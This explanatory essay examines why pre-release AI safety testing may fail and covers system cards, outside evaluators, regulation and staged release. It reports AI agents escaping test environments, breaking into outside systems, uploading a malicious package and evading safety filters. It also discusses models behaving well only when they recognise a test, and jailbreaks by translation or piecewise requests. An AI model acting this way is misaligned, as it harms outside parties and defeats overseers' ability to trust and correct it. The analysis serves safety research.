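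In the *King Lear problem*, a system behaves well only while people have power over it, like the two daughters who flatter Lear until he has given them his kingdom. Karnofsky compares this with Volkswagen, which programmed engines to turn on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests, so the cars emitted up to 40 times more nitrogen oxide on the road. He guesses that regulators caught the company by testing cars on the road and working out how the software cheated. An AI developer can't run an equivalent road test, because that would give the system a real chance to disempower humanity. The developer also may not understand the system well enough to work out how it cheats.

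The *lab mice problem* is that researchers have to study today's systems to learn about ones that don't yet exist. When Karnofsky wrote the essay, he knew of hardly any models that deceived or manipulated their supervisors. He expected this shortage of examples to be temporary, and it has eased. The agents that broke out of test environments in 2026, described below, gave researchers real misbehaviour to study.

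AI systems far more capable than humans raise what Karnofsky calls the *first contact problem*. They might coordinate so well that people could not trust one to supervise another, or change their own internal workings to mislead inspectors. Methods that worked on human-level systems could then fail without visible signs. This is the most speculative of the four problems, and Karnofsky doesn't think anyone should be highly confident about it either way.

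He ends with an analogy from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it, using an interview or work trial the child designed. Some applicants want to help, some only want to please the child and some want to steal the money. Applied to diverse testers, the analogy suggests that a panel of eight-year-olds from forty countries would ask better questions than one child, and might expose an applicant who treats some children worse than others. It would probably not expose a competent thief, because all the children are poorly equipped to judge adults.

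### Before and after

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a stricter version of the King Lear argument in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "Before" is the time when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction. "After" is when it could do so if it preferred to. Developers can test safely only in the first period, but they need the results to hold in the second.

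In their example, you are thinking of making a co-worker called Bob dictator of your country. You could first make him the mock dictator of a town and see whether he abuses the position. But the townspeople are watching, and they can still beat him up and deny him the job. As the real dictator, he could order the army to intimidate parliament. That option is very different from those he had in the town, so you would learn little from the trial about whether he would take it.

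Developers could try to improve these tests by fooling the AI into thinking that it has a real chance to seize power. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI weak enough to fall for the trick differs from one that wouldn't, and that being told you have a weapon differs from building one yourself and understanding it in detail. To predict from the test how the stronger system would behave, a developer needs a theory of how such systems think and how their thinking changes as they become more capable. Nobody can test that theory in the conditions where it matters until it is too late to correct it.

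They also expect the warning signs to be small. Newton's mechanics made excellent predictions for everything people could observe, apart from a few anomalies such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, but it fails badly near the speed of light. If Earth's survival had depended on an interstellar delivery planned with Newton's equations, scientists would have had an enormous amount of evidence for going ahead, and a regulator who refused because of Mercury's orbit would have looked ridiculous.

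A test that gives an AI no real chance of taking over can't reproduce the conditions in which it has one. But all engineering involves some difference between test conditions and real ones, and the size of that difference matters. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that space probe designers sometimes succeed on the first try when they understand very well what they are doing, but think AI developers understand far too little to do the same.

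### A gradual crossing

The Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak doubts that there will be a single day on which AI changes everything. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, published on Windows on Theory, he points out that AI is much better at some things than at others and that industries will adopt it at different speeds. People may recognise the arrival of general AI only in retrospect, as they do with recessions. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet and reject the idea of it as a separate, superintelligent species.

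If they are right, developers should see many smaller failures as systems slowly take on more important work, and can learn from each. The escapes in 2026 look like warnings of this sort, since they were serious but survivable and people noticed them. According to Fortune (2026), more than 1,100 people working at leading AI companies signed an open letter in July after two OpenAI models reportedly broke out of a test environment. The letter asked the US government to back ways of controlling the pace of AI development.

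Barak also argues that the harm a hostile system can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. North Korea has an estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs. Two hundred years ago, that arsenal might have let it rule the world, but today it is a poor and isolated state. In the same way, a misaligned superintelligence would be less dangerous in a world with many well-behaved ones. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that having AIs police each other would itself have to work the first time it was needed.

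But gradual progress doesn't guarantee enough time to learn. Barak notes that commercial aviation now has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, but deaths per kilometre travelled took 50 years to fall about a hundredfold. He suggests AI may go from bicycles to spaceships in a decade. This also weakens Pinker's argument from the history of accidents, because societies could learn from crashes only when each one killed relatively few people and left everyone else time to study it. Paul Christiano long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and be made safe, but according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), he now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

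*The IABIED statement is not literally true*, a post by an employee of the European AI Office writing in a personal capacity, describes a different way to get from the "before" to the "after". ("IABIED" is short for the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book.) It starts with AIs about as capable as a smart person. Their developers give them tasks lasting months, catch them when they misbehave and retrain them. No single copy could take over the world or even get past a big company's security, so this all happens safely in the "before". The developers then run billions of copies at 100 times human speed. Together the copies would soon outdo humanity in science, business and war, which makes them a superintelligence by the book's definition, even though people have studied each member at length.

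The plan still involves a risky step, but that step is now an increase in the number of copies rather than a change in the AI. The writer concedes in the post that good behaviour might not carry over from one copy to billions, and says in the comments that actually following the plan would be deeply irresponsible. The writer claims only that failure isn't more than 90% likely. One commenter compares the plan to a rocket engine that has passed every simulation and component test and still almost certainly blows up at the first full-scale firing. A civilisation of human-level systems differs from a single system in many ways, any of which could go wrong.

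Neither side proposes to skip testing, and both accept that tests find many faults. They disagree about whether good behaviour by a system that can't take over is strong evidence about a system that can. If behaviour changes smoothly as systems gain power, each round of tests is a fair guide to the next step. But if behaviour depends on whether a bid for control would succeed, a system could behave perfectly until it was able to take control, then change suddenly.

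Pinker rejects an earlier premise of the argument. He thinks that intelligence consists of many separate abilities, that it doesn't bring a desire for domination, and that knowledge comes only from slow contact with the world. If he is right, AI may never be able to take control from people. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that each generation of models has been more capable than the last, and that nobody has a convincing reason why progress should stop just short of human ability. The record since 2018 supports Alexander on continued progress, but it doesn't show whether a more capable system would seek power.

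Experiments could narrow the disagreement a little. Researchers could put models in simulated settings where cheating gradually becomes more rewarding and harder to detect. A steady rise in misbehaviour would support the smooth view, while a sudden jump after a long run of good behaviour would support Yudkowsky and Soares. They could still object that the models might have known the setting was fake.

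### A thousand testers and one model

That objection has become more practical since 2025, when researchers found that leading models could tell records of tests from records of real use much better than chance. Some models also wrote in their step-by-step reasoning that they were probably being tested. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with this recognition in one of its models, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

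This means that developers can no longer assume a model behaves in tests as it ordinarily does. It does not prove that models hide dangerous aims. Many tests are easy to recognise because they have implausible stories and convenient opportunities for wrongdoing, and a model can notice this without changing its behaviour.

Adding testers also helps much less if a model behaves well whenever its input looks like a test. A thousand Swahili speakers provide close to a thousand separate chances of finding the clock error, because each writes differently. But if the model classes them all as testers, they all see the same good behaviour, even if they differ in age, language and profession. The correlation between their results is then close to one, so the effective sample size, introduced earlier, is little more than one for a thousand conversations.

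The effect on a developer's confidence is easy to calculate. Say there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model shows it in 1% of conversations if it doesn't recognise the test. After 1,000 clean conversations, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to about one in 200,000. Now add a 20% chance that a dangerous model recognises every test and behaves itself throughout. The same 1,000 clean conversations lower the probability of danger only to

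(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2) ≈ 2.2%

A million further conversations would leave the figure at 2.2%. Reducing the chance that the model recognises the tests from 20% to 10% would lower the figure to about 1.1%. In this situation, a developer should spend its money on making tests harder to recognise rather than longer.

A dangerous model may also fail to recognise some tests. If it fails to recognise one test conversation in 1,000, and behaves dangerously in 1% of those, testers will see the behaviour in one conversation in 100,000. By the rule of three, the developer needs about 300,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, which is too many for recruited testers but possible with automated ones.

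Varied people might help here indirectly. Someone asking about their own rash or landlord has a real question, so their message doesn't look like a test. Developers can get such messages through staged release or by replaying old conversations, as OpenAI's Deployment Simulation does. But these messages come from ordinary life, where almost nobody offers a chatbot control of an army. Even a perfectly realistic test can therefore lack the opportunity that Yudkowsky and Soares worry about.

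### Help for a few experts

Most of this concerns systems that act badly on their own, but a person could also use a system to cause a catastrophe. To test whether a chatbot would help a trained biologist make a pathogen more contagious, a developer needs testers who know what such a person would ask and raters who can tell a working method from confident nonsense. A virologist can fill either role, but members of a panel chosen to match the national census probably can't.

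Language still matters somewhat, because an attacker can write in whichever language works best. Translating requests into Zulu was once enough to get past GPT-4's refusals. But a developer can easily check for this by having a specialist's questions translated, so it doesn't need to recruit a virologist from every country.

Even good specialists can't show that an attack is impossible, only that they didn't manage it. Barak argues that detection matters more than refusal for this reason. Someone trying to get past refusals needs to succeed only once, and if each attempt has a 1% chance, they have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 attempts. If the developer is also looking for suspicious requests and has a 1% chance of flagging each attempt, the attacker has the same 99% chance of being flagged at least once.

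An attacker who keeps trying may get the answer before being flagged. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 5% chance of a flag, this happens about one time in six. That is far below the near certainty of success without flagging, but still too high if the answer could help cause a pandemic.

Barak would add "know your customer" checks, so that the company knows who is asking. These also help with questions whose answers have both good and bad uses. If nine in ten people asking about a point of biology are doing honest research, looking more closely at a few of them avoids the waste of refusing everyone. The checks take staff time and, as Barak acknowledges, reduce privacy. Testers can help set up the alarm by trying to slip past it. Varied testers are clearly useful here, because honest users from an underrepresented group may write in ways that set it off by mistake.

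### Agents that left the test

An agent that uses software tools can do damage that no one asked for. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

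Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, although the company found no attempt at concealment. They believed that real systems were part of a test and behaved worse than they should have, whereas the usual worry about evaluation awareness is that a model will recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use. A developer that tells its models that nothing is real may be training or encouraging them to discount evidence to the contrary.

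The incidents also show that testing carries risks of its own, even before release. The models entered systems whose owners had not volunteered to take part. A more varied set of testers would not have protected those owners, but someone checking the network connection might have. A test that deliberately gives a powerful agent the chance to do harm needs containment at least as reliable as the safeguards after release, because it is designed to find behaviour that could cause harm outside the test.

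Derek Thompson's *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (2026) describes a similar case at OpenAI, in which agents coordinated unauthorised missions to break out of their test environment and attack the website Hugging Face. The agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages about what they were doing and often wrote out their reasoning, which gave investigators an unusually full record. Pinker observed in 2018 that no program had made a move towards taking over the lab. Breaking out of a test is still a long way from taking over a laboratory, let alone a country, but his observation is now much less reassuring.

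A tester who types questions into a chat window has little chance of finding this kind of failure, whatever their background, because it depends on which tools the agent has, what it can access and how long it runs. Security engineers and system administrators have the most relevant experience. People from the places where the agent will work can still help make the task realistic, for example by describing the forms, payment systems and informal workarounds that a real office uses.

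### Many systems at once

Some disasters would not appear in any single conversation. If a bank were rumoured to be in trouble, a million customers might ask the same chatbot whether to move their savings. It would be reasonable to tell each of them that moving the money might be safer, but if they all did so on the same morning, the bank would fail. Diverse testers could ask the question in many languages, and raters could approve every answer, without anyone noticing this risk.

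The *IABIED* post raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. Months of trials with one AI show how it behaves alone, but not how billions of copies would behave after influencing one another, or whether a single malicious message could spread through all of them. The post suggests giving copies slightly different filters, so that the same message doesn't break every one, and having newer copies watch older ones. For failures like these, making the copies differ would matter more than testing them on a more diverse group of people.

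Developers can test groups of agents together, as happened accidentally in the Hugging Face episode. But a trial with a hundred agents gives only limited evidence about how a million would behave, and nobody can test in advance how a whole economy would respond. Central banks and regulators watch for similar herd behaviour among human investors. To do the same for AI systems, they would need data from several AI companies, because one company's tests don't cover its competitors' systems, which also contribute to the problem.

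### Looking inside and limiting access

If behaviour alone can't show whether a system is safe, a developer can try to inspect how the system produces that behaviour. *Mechanistic interpretability* research tries to work out what the numbers inside a model represent and how they lead to an answer. Karnofsky hopes it could detect deception directly, and thinks a model's internal workings would be considerably harder to disguise than its behaviour.

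In the earlier calculation, 1,000 clean conversations left a 2.2% chance that the model was dangerous, and more conversations didn't lower it. Suppose an inspection would catch 70% of the models that behave well only because they recognise tests, and never flags a safe model. A clean inspection would then lower the chance to about 0.7%. The inspection helps because it fails for different reasons than the conversations do, which is why Littlewood and colleagues argue for mixing methods.

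No inspection method has a known success rate like that, and Barak doubts that interpretability will become reliable enough. The processes inside models are probably messy, so any explanation simple enough to understand will leave out cases. Barak would use interpretability to diagnose problems, for instance to find which of two training methods produces more deception. Yudkowsky and Soares add that an inspection method tested on weaker models may stop working on stronger ones. Still, a rough, independent check seems more useful than another thousand testers whom the model treats alike.

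Karnofsky also suggests training models to deceive while they are still too weak to do much harm. Researchers could then check whether their methods catch the known deception. For systems already in use, a developer can examine a random sample of their output far more thoroughly than usual, perhaps with help from other AI systems. A model that lies only when it expects to get away with it would then have fewer chances to lie undetected.

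Limits on access help even if every one of these checks fails. An agent that can't send money can't empty an account, even if it is malicious, misunderstands its instructions or is tricked by a criminal's message. Developers can cap spending, keep agents off the internet and require a person to approve actions that can't be undone. They should also test these limits, since the misconfigured connection in Anthropic's tests was a failure of such a limit.

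Such limits make a system less useful. An agent without internet access can't book a flight, and a research agent that has to wait for approval at every step may be slower than a person. Developers will therefore want to relax the limits as they come to trust the system. Relaxing them in small steps produces evidence about how the system behaves with its current access, but not about how it will behave with more.

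## What developers and regulators do with the results

Premise 6 is that the developer acts on what its testers and raters find. Outsiders can rarely check this, because the developer usually decides which findings to publish. The main public evidence is the *system card*, a report on a new model's tests that the developer publishes at release.

### What the companies disclose

The table compares three documents from 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 dates from 1 September. The two names refer to one model with different safeguards, and only vetted customers can use Mythos, the less restricted version. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed two days later. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) is a short announcement about the model Muse Spark that refers readers to a separate report for detailed results.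 "Not stated" means the document doesn't mention the matter, though the company may still have tested for it.

| | Anthropic, system card | OpenAI, system card | Meta, announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages in safety tests | Seven, with results pooled | No heading for languages in the first nine sections | Not stated |
| Source of the test inputs | Written prompts, simulated users, crowd workers, outside security testers | Difficult real conversations, human red teamers, attacking models | Thousands of scenarios, authors not stated |
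| Results by subgroup of users | None by language in the main safety results | Separate results for under-18s | Not stated |
| Changes before release | New instructions on self-harm in Anthropic's own app | Pause of internal work that lacked new safeguards | Not stated |

Anthropic tested harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian, so the results don't directly show how the model responds in other languages, such as Swahili. The results are also averaged over the seven languages, which could hide a much higher failure rate in one of them. In Anthropic's app, 99.53% of the answers were harmless. If each language had the same number of prompts and every failure came from one language, the failure rate in that language would be 3.3%, seven times the average. Without the app's instructions, 94.67% of the answers were harmless, and the same calculation gives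 a failure rate of 37%. The real gaps are probably far smaller, but the averages can't rule these out. Anthropic presumably already has the figures for each language, so publishing them would take almost no effort.

The company also ran a benchmark on age, race, gender, disability and social class. One question describes a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old at a book club and asks which was forgetful, although the text doesn't include the answer. The model correctly answered "unknown" to every question of this type. This is evidence about how the model talks about old people, but unlike a disaggregated evaluation, it doesn't show whether a 78-year-old user gets worse answers than a 22-year-old.

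OpenAI reported results for under-18s in six categories, including self-harm, eating disorders and emotional reliance, and the new model did better than its predecessor in all of them. Many of the prompts came from real use, which provides realistic inputs without asking teenagers to try to provoke harmful responses. But the scores measure how well the model follows OpenAI's rules for teenagers, and OpenAI cautions that these deliberately hard cases don't show how often failures happen in ordinary use. None of the headings that OpenAI lists for the first nine sections is for another age group, or for race, disability or nationality.

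It is harder to find out who did the testing. Anthropic hires crowd workers for safety evaluation and adversarial testing. The card describes its standards for their pay and working conditions, but that section doesn't give their languages, countries or ages. To test longer conversations, Anthropic's policy experts write a character with aims and tactics, and an older Claude model plays that character. Anthropic can repeat this test on every new model, but it has the usual drawbacks of simulated users.

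### A finding that changed a product

In these simulated conversations, Anthropic's policy experts noticed that the new model sometimes treated self-harm as a valid way of coping by acknowledging that it can bring relief. The model also sometimes reinforced people's fears about seeking help. Before launch, Anthropic responded by adding instructions to its app that steer Claude away from describing self-harm as effective, even when the user does so first.

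Anthropic says this only partly solved the problem. In longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, the model responded appropriately 60% of the time without the app's instructions and 94% of the time with them. The second figure reflects all of the instructions, so the new lines account for only part of the improvement. Other companies that build products on the model don't automatically get the instructions, although Anthropic encourages them to write something similar. Someone in distress could therefore get less safe answers from another company's app than from Anthropic's.

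So premise 6 held for at least one product. The case provides less evidence about diverse testers, because specialists found the fault by reading conversations with software. People who have harmed themselves might have noticed it too, or noticed something the specialists missed. They might also have found the test distressing, as participants in the Korean study did.

A finding can also leave a release unchanged. An outside partner saw the same model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it wasn't supposed to reach. Anthropic rated the incident low severity, published it and released the model. That may well have been the right decision, but readers have to take the severity rating largely on trust.

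### Three weeks with an unreleased model

Outside evaluators can reduce the need to trust developers. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives an unusually exact account of one such test. OpenAI gave SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, access to the model on 26 October and received preliminary findings on 30 October. SecureBio got updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

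SecureBio found that an early version, with its outer filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening. After hearing this, OpenAI supplied a changed version that refused every such request. This is about as clear an example of premise 6 as outsiders are likely to see. The practical benefit is less certain, because the versions with OpenAI's full safeguards had already refused these requests. The change would matter if someone got past the filters.

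The whole process took 22 days, which was enough for specialists who arrived with their questions already written. The four-week trials of emotional dependence would still have been running on launch day, and a company that had to recruit people in forty countries might barely have started. Short access periods therefore favour testing for failures that a few experts can find quickly, and leave less time to study harms that develop slowly or to include people who are hard to recruit.

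Anthropic's outside testers worked under similar limits. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to help exploit known software flaws. It never got a working attack from the model alone, but in four sessions it got one by asking for harmless-looking pieces and using a less capable model to complete the attack. Finding this method took skill and patience, and there is little reason to think a tester's age or nationality would have made much difference.

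Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding this kind of work, but Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports many questions about the science and the evaluators' independence. An evaluator who depends on a company for access has a reason not to annoy it. Governments could reduce that pressure by requiring audits and choosing the auditors. News From The States (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all*, reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, though lawmakers are still learning what auditors do. Independence also wouldn't make the auditors diverse. A team of independent biologists, for example, is no more likely than a company's own staff to ask about Swahili time expressions such as *saa mbili*.

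The public usually sees the results too late to influence the launch. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on the day it released the model, and SecureBio released its public summary two weeks later. Critics who find a gap in such documents can hope to influence only a later update or the next model.

### Which rules bind

Several laws and official guidelines deal with testing, but they protect different people from different things. Some are binding and others are advice.

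| Rule | Force | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding once the duties apply | Testing before sale, and data that suitably represent the people the system is meant for |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Binding, with duties from August 2025 for new models | Evaluation that includes adversarial testing, reduction of large-scale risks, reports of serious incidents |
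| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary, as a way to show compliance with the Act | Detailed methods for assessing severe risks, usually with independent evaluators |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | Binding since January 2026 | A published safety framework, reports on new models, reports of critical incidents |
| FDA draft guidance on AI-enabled devices | Advice | Performance figures for subgroups such as age, sex and race |
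| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Advice | Evaluations with human participants who represent the relevant population |

The EU's rules on high-risk systems, which cover AI used in areas such as hiring, education and credit, come closest to requiring diversity. The developer's training and test data must be "sufficiently representative", have suitable statistical properties for the groups on whom the system will be used, and reflect the place and setting of use. Because these requirements apply to data, a company could meet them with well-chosen records and no diverse testers, much as NIST used existing photographs to test face recognition.

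To compare groups, a developer also has to know who belongs to each one, and European privacy law restricts the use of data on ethnicity and health. The EU AI Act allows developers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards, when other data isn't enough.

The Act permits trials of high-risk systems in real-world conditions before sale, but doesn't require them. A trial can last six months, with one possible extension of six more. A company normally needs an approved plan and the informed consent of participants, who can withdraw at any time. It must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions, which rules out trials of any system whose effects can't be undone.

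Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the duties for most high-risk systems were to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The duties for general-purpose models started earlier, and the Act allowed the Commission to fine their providers from August 2026.

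FDA guidance is formally only advice, but a company that ignores it takes a risk, because the agency must review many kinds of medical device before they can be sold in the United States, and its reviewers can ask for missing subgroup results. In January 2025 the agency proposed that makers of pulse oximeters test them on at least 150 people with a range of skin tones, up from ten in its earlier advice. NIST's framework is voluntary unless a customer or a law requires it.

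These rules don't specifically cover the insulin question, and none of the six was written to protect a user in Mombasa. A general-purpose chatbot doesn't become a high-risk system or a medical device merely because somebody asks it about a dose. The rules for the most capable models do apply to the model behind the chatbot, but they focus on large-scale dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

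The companies' own plans concentrate on the same dangers. Anthropic's (2026) proposal for US regulation would require developers to test for a defined set of catastrophic risks, publish what they find and answer to a government agency with authority to act. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control. It makes sense to start with failures that nobody can correct afterwards, but this mostly leaves the failures that diverse testers seem best at finding to the developer's discretion.

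### Releasing a model in stages

No advance test covers everything, so developers often release a model in stages, widening access only if nothing serious goes wrong. As long as the model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can switch everyone back to the old version, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

Suppose the company's chatbot handles a million conversations a day, 2% of them in Swahili, and one Swahili conversation in 20 goes wrong. A full release then causes 1,000 failures a day, and a release to 1% of users causes ten. If one affected user in 100 complains, the company will get its first complaint after an average of 100 failures, whichever way it releases the chatbot. That takes a little over two hours with the full release and ten days with the small one. If the company then needs five days to understand the complaint and correct the fault, the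 full release causes another 5,000 failures in that time, and the small one causes 50.

Staging therefore limits the damage while the company works out what to do, but it doesn't reduce the number of failures that occur before the company notices a fault. It can also give false reassurance, because there is a 50% chance that no Swahili speaker will complain in the first week of the small release. If the complaint form is in English and only one affected user in 1,000 fills it in, that chance rises to 93%. In that case, a company with a policy of widening access after a week without such complaints would usually expose more users to the fault.

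One remedy is to include more Swahili speakers in the small release. If they made up 20% of it instead of 2%, the company would get about one complaint a day even at the original complaint rate, and would almost certainly hear of the problem within a week. But more Swahili speakers would get wrong answers about their medicines during that week. The company could reduce the harm by recruiting volunteers, warning them about the risk and having a nurse check the replies.

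Developers tend to choose their first users for reasons other than diversity. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a release to a limited set of organisations first, then to paying ChatGPT users and software developers over the following days. Before that, OpenAI had restricted the model's use among its own staff. It also planned to give a group of testers access to the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities before expanding access for defensive work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for the less restricted version. According to Futurum's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, Google also reserves its most cyber-capable version for vetted users.

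These arrangements are sensible precautions against misuse, but they also mean that the earliest users are often staff, security specialists and business customers, who can resemble the people who already tested the model. By monitoring its own staff's use, Anthropic caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters and broken permission checks in fewer than one in 10,000 monitored responses. A small pilot by outsiders could easily have missed behaviour that rare. However, staff use reveals little about how the model treats someone who writes in Swahili about insulin, and a rollout that reaches everyone else within days leaves developers little time to find out.

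### What monitoring overlooks

After release, developers rely partly on software to detect problems. Meta says it monitors live traffic for unexpected problems because "no evaluation is exhaustive". Anthropic enforces its policies in real time and looks for new kinds of misuse and attack. But a filter that looks for weapons or fraud would not flag a misread clock time, because the error involves no misuse and the conversation looks normal.

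Abdullahi and colleagues found that guard models can miss even failures they should recognise when the text is in certain languages. If a developer uses the same guard model to test its chatbot and later to monitor it, many of the failures missed in testing will be missed again. Fewer alerts could then mean either that the chatbot has improved or that more of its users are writing in languages the guard model handles badly.

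Public records of failures have a similar bias. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, depends largely on press articles, and most of its reports are in English. For a failure to appear there, someone usually has to recognise it, a journalist has to write about it, and a contributor has to find the article. If two countries have the same number of serious failures, but the database records one in 50 from the first and one in 1,000 from the second, the first will seem to have 20 times as many. Developers who use such records to decide what to test next will send still more testers to the places they already know best.

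Developers would learn about more failures if users could complain in their own language, and if clinics or consumer groups that hear about problems first agreed to report them. Developers can also check a random sample of conversations from each language, which can reveal failures that nobody reported if the reviewer is able to recognise them.

### When a release can't be undone

Withdrawing a hosted model is technically easy. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* records that both models became unavailable on 12 June 2026 after a US government export-control directive. A developer could use the same mechanism to withdraw a model with a dangerous fault.

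Withdrawing a system after the first serious incident is too late if that incident is already a catastrophe. Even if the misread clock times cause 100 failures before the first complaint, the company can still protect later users. If a single answer helps someone start a pandemic, it doesn't matter much that only 1% of users had access. A slow release still reduces the number of people who could misuse the system in the meantime, but the developer can't count on learning from the first failure of this kind.

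A developer can't recall a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, once it has published them. Anyone who has downloaded them can run the model on their own computers. The developer can publish a corrected version, but it can't delete the old copies, see how people use them or stop someone from removing the safeguards. It can share the weights with a few partners first, but it can no longer limit who has them after the first public download. Testing before release is therefore the developer's last good chance to keep a dangerous version out of circulation. Meta applies its framework to open models as well as closed ones.

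Releasing a model openly also lets researchers who speak Yoruba or Bengali test it without asking the developer for access, as Gaikwad did with a laptop and a small Llama model. They may find failures that the developer's staff would never have looked for. The developer can use the findings in its next model, but people may go on using the faulty one for years.

### The charge of security theater

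Critics sometimes call red teaming "security theater", meaning it makes a product look safe without making it safer. The charge is hardest to answer when no result could have stopped the release. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) makes this kind of complaint about Anthropic's November assessment of biological risk. Anthropic had asked teams of experts to work on difficult scientific problems with Claude Mythos 5.2. In one scenario, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Anthropic concluded that the model remained below its next danger threshold.

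Mowshowitz agrees with that conclusion but asks what number would have led to the opposite one. Without an answer, a series of models can all pass even though each is slightly more capable than the last. A developer can guard against this by writing down the limit before the test begins. The chatbot company might decide, for instance, not to launch in any language in which more than one in 1,000 medical conversations contains a dangerous error. To be reasonably sure of meeting that limit, it would need about 3,000 test conversations per language with no dangerous errors, and it would have to decide early whether to pay for them.

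The repairs to Claude's instructions and to GPT-6.2 Astra are evidence against the charge in its broadest form, as is OpenAI's response to its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The company built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. The company later added a warning to the system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. The warning is justified because models can learn what a particular test looks like.

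The best evidence on failures confined to one group comes from 2019, when Raji and Buolamwini retested face classifiers and included Amazon and Kairos, two companies that *Gender Shades* had not covered. Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women was about 31% and Kairos's about 23%, far above the improved rate of Microsoft, which *Gender Shades* had covered. This wasn't a controlled experiment, and the companies may have differed in other ways, but the pattern suggests that naming companies and publishing each group's error rate led them to fix the problem without any law requiring it.

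That test came after release, and it used photographs rather than diverse testers. It worked under favourable conditions, since the failure was easy to measure, embarrassing and fairly cheap to fix. Public pressure is likely to be weaker when a fault affects people whom journalists seldom write about, or when fixing it would delay a profitable launch. A legal duty to test would matter more in those cases, but it would also give companies a reason to train their systems for the official test, or even to cheat, as Volkswagen did on diesel emissions tests. Regulators could make that harder by keeping some test questions secret, changing them regularly, and asking people in affected groups to write new ones.
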